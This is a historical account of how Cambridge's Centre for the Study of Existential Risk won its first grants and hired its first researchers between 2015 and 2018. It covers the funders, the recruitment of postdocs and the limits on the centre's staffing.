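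The advertised post was on ethics, with the economist Partha Dasgupta. The researcher would examine the limits of standard cost-benefit analysis for judging how important it is to reduce extreme technological risk, and develop a version better suited to the subject. Finally, the researcher would compare the importance of reducing these risks with that of other global priorities.

In a standard analysis, an economist multiplies each possible harm by its probability, expresses the result in money and then discounts it, counting harms for less the further in the future they are. All of these steps are difficult when the harm is human extinction. Nobody has reliable probabilities for it. Economists often price a life by what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves, which is a poor guide to the value of everyone alive, let alone of people not yet born.

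Discounting has the largest effect. At a rate of 3 per cent a year, a death 200 years from now counts for less than one three-hundredth of a death today, so almost any catastrophe looks unimportant if it is far enough away. But without discounting, the enormous number of people who might live in future can outweigh every present need, including the needs of people now dying of preventable diseases. Many people find both results hard to accept.

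The answer mattered to the founders because Rees had used an informal cost-benefit analysis to argue for the centre, saying that even a tiny reduction in risk would repay the centre's cost. If the researcher found that such reasoning fails for very small changes in very uncertain risks, CSER would have needed a better argument for its existence.

CSER did not name the project's funder in the advertisement. In a 2014 LessWrong comment, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that one foundation seemed to have awarded CSER its first grant, and that foundation is the most likely candidate. The timing fits, since a grant confirmed late that year would have allowed CSER to advertise in April and have people working by autumn. If this foundation was the funder, the "considerably larger" application he was finishing at the time of the comment may have been the one to Templeton. This is a guess, and he did not name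 either foundation.

Four later donors to CSER may also have funded the project, but little connects any of them with it. In *Fundraising Success*, a notice about money for 2019 to 2024, the centre's directors, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes, thanked the Isaac Newton Trust, the Hauser-Raspe Foundation, the Blavatnik Family Foundation and the Grantham Foundation, among others. They did not say when any of the four had first given.

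The Isaac Newton Trust, which Trinity College founded to support research and education at Cambridge, can more or less be ruled out. CSER does not appear in the lists of research grants in the Trust's *Annual Report* for 2013–14 (published in 2015), 2014–15 or 2015–16. The Trust's ordinary grants were also too small. At FHI's cost per person, four researchers for two years would have cost nearly £500,000, and in the two years to June 2016 the Trust approved no research grant of more than £60,000. It also normally required applicants to raise at least an equal amount from outside Cambridge, so even with a grant from the Trust, CSER would have needed another funder.

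The Isaac Newton Trust's first known grant to CSER is the five-year one in the 2019 notice. From 2016–17 the Trust made larger "strategic" grants of up to £1 million over five years. CSER's may have been one of them, although the Trust's *Annual Report* does not list it among those for 2018–19. The Trust had already helped CSER indirectly by giving £2.5 million between 2000 and 2010 to CRASSH, which became CSER's host.

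The first gifts from the other three funders cannot be dated. Hermann Hauser, who was behind the Hauser-Raspe Foundation, was one of CSER's early advisers, so an early gift from him would not be surprising, but there is no record of one. The gap matters a little because Ó hÉigeartaigh had argued that outside money makes a centre look more reputable, and funders do little for a centre's reputation if nobody can identify them.

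### The joint grant with Oxford

On 1 July 2015 FHI and CSER jointly won £1 million for technical and policy research on machine intelligence. The grant came from the Future of Life Institute, a Boston charity that Tallinn had helped found the year before. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) names Musk and the Open Philanthropy Project, an American grant-maker, as the original sources of the money.

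Musk had given $10 million in January 2015 for research on keeping AI "robust and beneficial". The institute received nearly 300 applications, put them through academic review and awarded almost $7 million in this first round. The Oxford and Cambridge grant was the largest, at over a fifth of the total, and was to pay for a joint centre where computer scientists, mathematicians, philosophers and policy analysts would work together.

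It is not known how much of the £1 million reached Cambridge. FHI seems to have been the senior partner. The university's announcement was about making FHI the world's largest institute working on smarter-than-human AI, and everyone it quoted worked at FHI. CSER's share may have paid for a single job. In December, Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that CSER would hire a postdoctoral researcher in AI policy the following spring, though he did not say which grant would pay for the post. At FHI's cost per person, employing one researcher for three years would have used less than a fifth of the money.

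Even a small share would have been useful to CSER. Price and Bostrom had wanted joint research since their first application to the European Research Council, and this was the first large sum they had won for it. But the new programme was much narrower than the European one. It covered AI, and nothing in the announcement suggests that it could also fund work on engineered diseases or on the general science of risk that they had proposed in 2013.

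### The Centre for the Future of Intelligence

Cambridge announced the biggest award of the year on 3 December 2015. The Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that funds research in most academic subjects, had granted the university £10 million over ten years for a Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. Price was to direct the new centre, with the machine-learning researcher Zoubin Ghahramani as his deputy. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015) explained in the accompanying news release, *$15 Million Granted by Leverhulme to New AI Research Center at Cambridge*, that the proposal had been developed at CSER but that the new centre would be separate from it.

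The terms of the award largely explain why it did not fund CSER. The Leverhulme Trust was paying for new centres that would carry its name, and CSER already existed, with its own name, donors and programme. In its newsletter, the Trust described the centre it funded as one of its first Research Centres, each worth up to £10 million over ten years. Another in the same group was for forensic science.

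CSER and the new centre also differed in subject. CSER studied AI mainly as a possible cause of catastrophe, while the new centre would also consider the benefits of AI, different kinds of intelligence, and nearer problems such as autonomous weapons. The new centre had no reason to study viruses or biodiversity loss. If Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh had sought money for CSER as it was, they would have been asking the Trust to fund several subjects that had little to do with one another. By proposing a centre on intelligence, they could offer a single subject and invite people interested in AI but not in extinction.

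Some of the money would go to branches of the centre outside Cambridge, at Oxford under Bostrom, at Imperial College London under Murray Shanahan and at Berkeley under Stuart Russell. All three were CSER advisers. The partners expected to create about ten postdoctoral posts in total. They planned to appoint an executive director to start in October 2016, and most of the researchers would probably start in April 2017.

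Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the award's length was among the most important things about it. A researcher on a two-year contract has to start looking for the next job after about a year, and talented people may avoid a subject that offers nothing longer. He argued that with ten years of funding, they could expect lasting careers in it. Individual contracts might still be short, but researchers would have a better chance of getting another.

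CRASSH turned out to be a more valuable host than its modest early role had suggested. Price said that a proposal involving four universities and many disciplines "could not have been achieved without CRASSH's vision and expertise". CSER gained a well-funded neighbour to collaborate with, but it now had to share Price, its academic director, and Ó hÉigeartaigh had spent time on a proposal that brought CSER no money of its own. The two centres stayed close, and by 2019 Ó hÉigeartaigh was leading a joint programme on AI.

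| Project | Funder | Amount | Dates | Leaders or holders | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk | Not known | Not known | Two years; recruiting from April 2015 | CSER (Price, with Ó hÉigeartaigh as manager) | Up to four postdoctoral researchers on general methods and ethics |
| Joint Oxford and Cambridge AI centre | Future of Life Institute, with money from Musk and Open Philanthropy | £1 million; CSER's share not known | Announced 1 July 2015 | FHI and CSER | Technical and policy research on AI |
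| Managing Extreme Technological Risk | Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2,744,668 (about £1.8 million) | 1 October 2015 to 30 September 2018 | CSER (Price) | A model for studying and managing extreme technological risks |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | Leverhulme Trust | £10 million, none of it for CSER | Ten years; announced 3 December 2015 | Cambridge (Price and Ghahramani), with three other universities | Opportunities and dangers of AI |

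### Why foundations agreed when research councils had not

Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted after the two refusals that private foundations would be more open to this kind of research, and the awards of 2015 seem to prove him right. None of the funders appears to have published its reasons for funding the work. Templeton's record of its grant shows what CSER promised, but the foundation added a disclaimer that opinions on the page were not necessarily its own. In a video feature about the project, the Templeton World Charity Foundation stressed that AI was advancing rapidly without the regulation that exists in biology. It had already paid for the work by then, so this is weak evidence of what had persuaded it.

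CSER may have learned to ask for less, which could explain the Templeton grant but not the Leverhulme award. The Templeton grant was worth about €2.5 million over three years, roughly what the applicants to the European Research Council could have requested for each year of their programme. Leverhulme gave the new field about €14 million, close to the maximum award in the European competition, although it was spread over a longer period.

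The applicants had also changed how they described the work. In 2013 they had proposed "A New Science of Existential Risk" to the European council. Two years later they said they were working "towards" a science, and called the risks "extreme" and "technological". They were now promising less, and a reviewer could accept the new wording without agreeing that humanity might die out. The change may have helped, although nobody at CSER seems to have said they made it for that reason.

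The funders' aims probably mattered more. The European panel had compared CSER's proposal with projects from every field of research. The Future of Life Institute had money only for work on making AI safe and beneficial, so its applicants did not have to compete with other fields. The Leverhulme Trust had called for "bold, disruptive thinking", which made the lack of an established field less of a handicap. But most funders say they want bold research, and the phrase would explain the decision more convincingly if the Trust had also published its reviewers' opinions.

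Opinion also changed between the refusals and the awards. In that time Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, Musk gave his $10 million, and the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico, whose agenda for AI research the Leverhulme proposal built on. The European Research Council's award to Bostrom in August 2015 suggests that this change reached public funders too. At least part of the reason the foundations gave money when the councils had not is therefore that the foundations decided in 2015 and the councils in 2013. This explanation works best for AI, the only subject of two of the four awards in the table, and less well for the Templeton grant, which also covered other technologies.

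Some of the funders also knew the founders. Tallinn had helped to set up the Future of Life Institute, and Musk was on CSER's list of advisers. Rees had won the Templeton Prize in 2011, an award from the same family of charities, though there is no sign that this influenced the grant. A private foundation is free to support people it already trusts, and that may be a reasonable way to choose when a subject is untested. But these ties weaken the argument that outside money shows what disinterested scholars think. The Leverhulme award was probably the year's strongest evidence of disinterested support, but it was for a centre with a different name and a broader subject.

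The foundations may also have been less willing to fund CSER than this comparison suggests. CSER disclosed its refusals from the two research councils, but it did not publish a full list of its applications, and foundations rarely announce whom they have rejected. Some of the foundations that Ó hÉigeartaigh planned to approach in 2014 may well have turned it down.

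## Recruiting the first researchers, 2015 to 2016

CSER began looking for researchers on 22 March 2015. It offered up to four full-time postdoctoral posts on its two-year project, "Towards a Science of Extreme Technological Risk", with an application deadline of 24 April (CSER, 2015). Rees sent news of the posts to the Long Now Foundation, an American organisation that promotes long-term thinking, where he had once given a talk.

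Applicants needed a doctorate in a relevant subject by the time they started. Besides a curriculum vitae, a writing sample and two referees, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk wanted a research proposal of at most 1,500 words on what each applicant could contribute. It had three projects ready:

- *Ethics and evaluation*, with Partha Dasgupta. The researcher would adapt cost-benefit analysis to extreme risks.
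- *Horizon-scanning*, with William Sutherland. The researcher would consult experts and sift new information for early signs of danger.
- *Responsible innovation*, with Robert Doubleday of the Centre for Science and Policy. The researcher would look for ways to make the developers of powerful technologies more alert to risk without discouraging them from inventing things.

CSER would also consider people with projects of their own. In *Postdoctoral research positions at CSER (Cambridge, UK)*, Ó hÉigeartaigh explained that some of CSER's money for postdoctoral researchers was relatively unconstrained, so it could look broadly for candidates. He expected later calls to be narrower, because CSER would need people suited to particular grants.

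Ó hÉigeartaigh and the founders had spent two years raising the money to hire researchers. In their two years, the successful applicants were expected to publish in leading journals, write reports for governments and companies, produce articles for the public, organise workshops and help CSER apply for further funding.

### Questions from a possible applicant

Ó hÉigeartaigh also posted the call on LessWrong. A user called leplen commented that they had read the job description, the website and the biographies and still couldn't tell whom CSER wanted. The senior academics on the three projects were an economist, a conservation biologist and someone with a doctorate in geography, and leplen did not see what their fields had in common. Leplen also asked which journals would publish the research and what jobs the researchers might have two years later.

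Leplen worried most about supervision. Anyone who joined a prepared project would work under one professor in a well-defined discipline, which was "business as usual". But a postdoctoral researcher normally learns from a senior person in the same field, and a small interdisciplinary centre may not have one. Leplen had seen such centres use the researcher as a general helper on other people's projects, find a mentor elsewhere, or expect the newcomer to invent a whole line of research alone. At an older centre, an applicant could guess which was likely from previous researchers' publications, but CSER had no previous researchers.

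A volunteer called Ryan answered first. He said CSER would design any further projects largely around the people it hired, and pointed to the advisers at Cambridge as possible supervisors. He also agreed that future advertisements should be more specific.

Price, who had no account on the site, sent a reply through Ó hÉigeartaigh. He wrote that the three academics all wanted to apply their expertise to extreme risks from new technologies. He would not list the relevant fields, because some applicants would have ideas that he and his colleagues had not thought of. The subject was still taking shape, and he wanted "brilliant and committed people, to help us design it". He expected them to publish mainly in the journals of their home fields, which would also alert others in those fields to the risks. He thought most would probably stay in those fields for their later careers, with a few more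 specialised jobs as funding grew.

This was a reasonable way to define the subject. Public health also brings together doctors, statisticians, economists and lawyers who share a problem but not a method. But the definition gave people little help in deciding whether to apply. Ó hÉigeartaigh was more concrete, though the backgrounds he listed were so varied that they ruled out hardly anybody. For work on AI, engineered organisms, pandemics or geoengineering, he wrote, the field obviously needed computer scientists, biologists, epidemiologists and climate modellers. He added specialists in risk, philosophy of science, economics, law and international relations, and said that much of the biggest progress at FHI had come from people with less obvious backgrounds, such as cosmologists.

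Ó hÉigeartaigh proposed to arrange supervision case by case. The year before, he had helped a candidate apply for money to study the extreme risks of cooling the planet with sulphate particles in the atmosphere. The candidate wanted to model those risks and examine the social and political problems. CSER could advise on the politics but not on the modelling, so it found a climate specialist to advise the candidate, who would spend part of the post with the specialist's group in Germany. A computer scientist might divide the week between CSER and a technical group in Cambridge. Ó hÉigeartaigh admitted that if CSER could not find a way to support someone properly, that might be a good reason not to go ahead.

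The plan was sensible, but CSER had not yet tried it. The funder had turned down the geoengineering proposal, so the one arrangement he could describe in detail never began. He also said that FHI's researchers had often managed without such arrangements, and that he didn't think working there had ever harmed anyone's career. But he had helped to run FHI, and its researchers had joined an institute that had already been publishing for several years.

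Leplen had also been reluctant to write a three-page proposal that might only confuse its readers. Ó hÉigeartaigh offered to read half a page from anyone with similar doubts and say whether a full application was worthwhile. This was probably the most useful part of his answer, since people could find out with less work. Leplen replied that the position now sounded much more attractive.

### How CSER found its candidates

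Before the appointments were final, Ó hÉigeartaigh described the search in a comment on *One week left for CSER researcher applications* (Sean OH and Ryan, 2015), a reminder posted on LessWrong. He had used academic job boards, written to the top ten or twenty departments in the most relevant fields, and asked other organisations working on existential risk to spread the word. He had also asked small centres outside the field whose work he admired to suggest names, then asked the people they named for more. One such chain of referrals produced a strong applicant. It began with Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, and eventually reached an Australian biosecurity centre that Ó hÉigeartaigh had not heard of.

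The ten best candidates came in roughly equal numbers from the existential-risk community, ordinary academic advertising and these specialist networks. He thought that everyone CSER was hiring was new to the subject. That was encouraging for founders who wanted to enlarge the field, and it suggests that the extra searching was worthwhile. It also meant that the new team would depend heavily on its leaders for knowledge of earlier work in the field.

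A reader asked whether the field was shorter on money or talent. Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that CSER had turned away people he would usually have thought excellent, but the pool of top candidates "could have been deeper". He did not think one competition could settle the question. Tallinn later recalled a shortage of talent in 2011, but these applications suggest that by 2015 jobs were at least as scarce as people to fill them. CSER and FHI were already recommending applicants to each other.

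CSER advertised up to four posts and filled three. Hebden had reported in April that Ó hÉigeartaigh had raised enough for three researchers, so the number may have depended on funding. Shahar Avin started in September 2015, Yang Liu followed in October, and Bonnie Wintle was to arrive in February 2016.

Only Wintle took one of the prepared projects. She had studied plant ecology and then written a doctoral thesis at Melbourne on improving expert judgement in environmental decisions. According to her CRASSH staff profile, her task was to look for trends or signals that deserved policymakers' attention before the dangers surprised them. Such work relies on experts because a new technology may have no accidents to count. Experts can be overconfident, or follow whoever speaks first, so the method of questioning them matters.

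Avin had been a software engineer and had a Cambridge doctorate in the philosophy of science. According to CRASSH, his thesis was on how to allocate public money rationally to research projects. He first considered several possible projects, and by the following summer he was leading a group that classified global catastrophes by the critical systems they would damage, meaning the systems people need to survive. Two very different disasters might therefore belong together if both destroyed the food supply.

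Liu, who had just completed a philosophy doctorate at Columbia University, worked on logic and probability, according to CRASSH's *Yang Liu*. At CSER he studied the relation between advanced AI and decision theory, the theory of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and aims. Price shared this interest, so Liu had a senior colleague in his own discipline. This was closer to an ordinary academic apprenticeship than leplen had feared.

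### The second round

CSER advertised again on 5 October 2015, this time for the three-year project that the Templeton World Charity Foundation was funding. As Ó hÉigeartaigh had predicted, the jobs were more closely defined. CSER's *Four new positions at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* (2015) gave a deadline of 12 November and included the ethics and responsible-innovation projects, which nobody had taken up in the spring.

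The ethics post now included some harder questions. One was how to value very small chances of very large benefits. If an economist multiplies the two, a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a trillion future people is worth as much as saving a thousand people for certain. Many people would choose to save the thousand, but it is hard to say exactly what is wrong with the multiplication. The researcher would also consider population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. According to CSER's advertisement for the job, *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, the researcher would work under Dasgupta's guidance and Price's management.

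The philosopher Simon Beard took up the work in April 2016. The Hear This Idea podcast episode *S. J. Beard on Parfit, Climate Change, and Existential Risk* later listed some arguments for preventing extinction that don't depend on giving weight to people who may never exist. Extinction would cut short billions of present lives, probably with great suffering, and it might also betray earlier generations who worked trusting that others would continue what they began.

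A new post on "extreme risk and the culture of science" was close to Price's interest in scientists' reputations. The researcher would explore whether science as usually practised is badly suited to managing extreme risks. One topic was inductive risk, the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. A biologist who wrongly concludes that a modified virus is harmless may do far more damage than one who wrongly concludes that it is dangerous, so it may be right to demand stronger evidence for the first conclusion. Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science, began this work in June 2016. According to the University of Cambridge's summary, he later argued that research on existential risk needs a kind of creativity that most traditional sciences do not reward.

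Julius Weitzdörfer filled the responsible-innovation post in 2016. He was already teaching law at Cambridge and specialised in disasters, nuclear power and Japan. CSER had planned the project with Doubleday, but Weitzdörfer worked under Rees's direction, according to CSER's *Julius Weitzdörfer*.

The last advertised post was for an academic project manager, who would coordinate the research, represent CSER to governments and companies, and help develop the centre. This post also called for a doctorate or equivalent experience. Catherine Rhodes joined CSER in January 2016 from the University of Manchester, where she had studied the international governance of biotechnology. CRASSH's *Catherine Rhodes* records that her doctorate was part of a project to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons. At CSER she did both research and management.

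| Researcher | Discipline | Subject at CSER | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shahar Avin | Philosophy of science | Classifying global catastrophic risks | September 2015 |
| Yang Liu | Philosophy and logic | Decision theory for advanced AI | October 2015 |
| Catherine Rhodes | International relations | Biotechnology governance, with project management | January 2016 |
| Bonnie Wintle | Ecology and expert judgement | Horizon-scanning | February 2016 (planned) |
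| Simon Beard | Philosophy | Population ethics and alternatives to cost-benefit analysis | April 2016 |
| Adrian Currie | Philosophy of science | Extreme risk and the culture of science | June 2016 |
| Julius Weitzdörfer | Law | Disaster law and responsible innovation | 2016 |
| Tatsuya Amano | Ecology | Catastrophic changes in ecosystems | September 2016 (planned) |

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) dates its first "researchers", in the plural, to September 2015, but Avin seems to have been the only one that month. In *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* (2016), Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that CSER had grown from one researcher to eight between September 2015 and August 2016. Besides Price and himself, he named only seven postdoctoral researchers already at work, and said that Amano would start in September 2016. He probably included Amano in the eight, since counting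 himself or Price would have made the September 2015 figure higher than one.

The list did not yet include Lalitha Sundaram, the synthetic biologist who told the anniversary panel about her doubts in her first week. CSER was about to interview for a researcher on biological risks, and she may have taken that post.

### What became of leplen's worries

Price's answer about journals was mostly right. Currie published his argument about creativity in *Studies in History and Philosophy of Science*, and Beard published a paper on fairness between generations in *Philosophia*, both journals where a philosopher would naturally publish. However, the university chose these examples for an assessment of its philosophy research, so they may not be typical. In 2018 the group published its classification of catastrophes in *Futures*, an interdisciplinary journal. The six authors included an ecologist,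 a lawyer and an astronomer.

In the summer of 2016 Ó hÉigeartaigh could cite one published paper on horizon-scanning and several on decision theory, one of them under review at a philosophy journal. Much of the other work was still in preparation. This was a normal pace for a team whose members had mostly arrived within the past eight months, but a researcher on a two-year contract might have had to apply for the next job with very few publications from this one.

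Most of them nevertheless stayed in academia. Amano became a research fellow at the University of Queensland, according to CSER's *Tatsuya Amano*, and Weitzdörfer became a junior professor of East Asian law in Germany in 2020. Wintle returned to Melbourne to study how groups of experts make judgements, according to QAECO's *Bonnie Wintle*. Liu moved to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and Cambridge's philosophy faculty, then took a post in Hong Kong in 2022, according to HKUST's *Dr. LIU Yang*. These four careers fit Price's prediction that people would stay in their home fields.

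Others made careers in existential risk research. Rhodes was CSER's executive director from 2019 to 2021, according to CSER's *Catherine Rhodes*, and Beard became a senior research associate there. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Shahar Avin* listed Avin as an assistant research professor at CSER in 2026. Leplen's fear about jobs proved too pessimistic for this group, though nobody could have known that in 2015, when CSER had yet to raise the money that their careers there would depend on.

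### Too few support staff

By August 2016 CSER had plenty of research under way but too few people to run it. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that it had a greater shortage of staff for project management, communications, fundraising and administration than similar organisations. Most of its grants did not allow it to hire for such jobs. This may be one reason CSER had made its project manager's job a postdoctoral post, since a funder that would not pay for an administrator might still pay for a researcher who also managed projects. Rhodes could not do all this work, and CSER was already planning to look for another academic project manager.

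CSER had little administrative support even before it had a team. During the first recruitment round, Ó hÉigeartaigh apologised to unsuccessful candidates for not giving them individual feedback, explaining that he had "minimal support". A year later he apologised to the effective altruists for having been out of touch. CSER had not yet interviewed for an administrator, although it was preparing or helping with seven workshops between September and December 2016, as well as monthly public lectures. Someone hired for other work would presumably have to handle the invitations, rooms and travel.

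Ó hÉigeartaigh made operations his main fundraising priority for the coming year. Support staff are harder to justify to a funder than research because they do not produce papers, but without them, higher-paid researchers spend time on tasks such as booking hotels and produce fewer papers. He wanted more unrestricted money, both for operations and for sudden opportunities such as a timely workshop or a promising doctoral student.

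### Philosophers, lawyers and ecologists

Four of the eight researchers in the table were philosophers, two were ecologists, one was a lawyer and one specialised in international relations. None had trained mainly in computer science, virology or climate modelling, which were among the skills Ó hÉigeartaigh had told leplen were obviously needed. He acknowledged in 2016 that the first successful grants had leaned heavily towards philosophy and social science, and put this down partly to CSER's leadership, its early reputation and the opportunities it had found. Price was a philosopher, and CRASSH was a humanities centre.

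The team was right for some of the work. No virologist can say how much weight to give to people who may never be born, and a lawyer is better placed than a programmer to judge whether a rule could be enforced. The team was weaker on subjects where the risk depends on technical detail. CSER had hosted a debate about dangerous flu experiments early in 2015, but in the summer of 2016 none of the researchers it had hired could have repeated the calculations as an epidemiologist would.

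Collaborators filled some of the gaps. CSER worked with Cambridge's machine-learning group on technical AI safety and with the university's synthetic biologists on biological risks. The new Leverhulme centre was to recruit five researchers of its own in Cambridge, some for technical work on AI. Such partners cost CSER little, but they had their own work, and CSER could not set their priorities. Ó hÉigeartaigh hoped that later grants would pay for more scientists and engineers while keeping the philosophers.

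### Money until September 2018

The grants that paid for the team would also end together. The two research posts that CSER advertised in detail in autumn 2015 were funded only until 30 September 2018 "in the first instance", according to the advertisement for the ethics post and *Research Associate (Fixed Term)*, the advertisement for the post on the culture of science. A researcher who started in January 2016, as planned, would have had two years and nine months. Currie, who started in June, had at most two years and four months, and he left on 31 August 2018, a month before the funding was due to end.

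Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in 2016 that without new grants CSER's overall funding would end that September. He therefore planned to stop expanding and spend much of the next two years looking for money that CSER could use after 2018. This was prudent, because the European application alone had taken most of a year and failed. But the existing grants had left him short of staff for fundraising, among other jobs, which made those grants harder to replace.

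In the spring of 2018, CSER advertised for another horizon-scanner, with interviews on 20 April, less than six months before its original Templeton grant was to end (CSER, 2018). The new researcher would develop an online register of extreme technological risks and test methods for spotting them early. By then the Isaac Newton Trust had agreed to contribute £668,145 over five years towards CSER's salaries, which covered part of the funding gap (Isaac Newton Trust, 2018).
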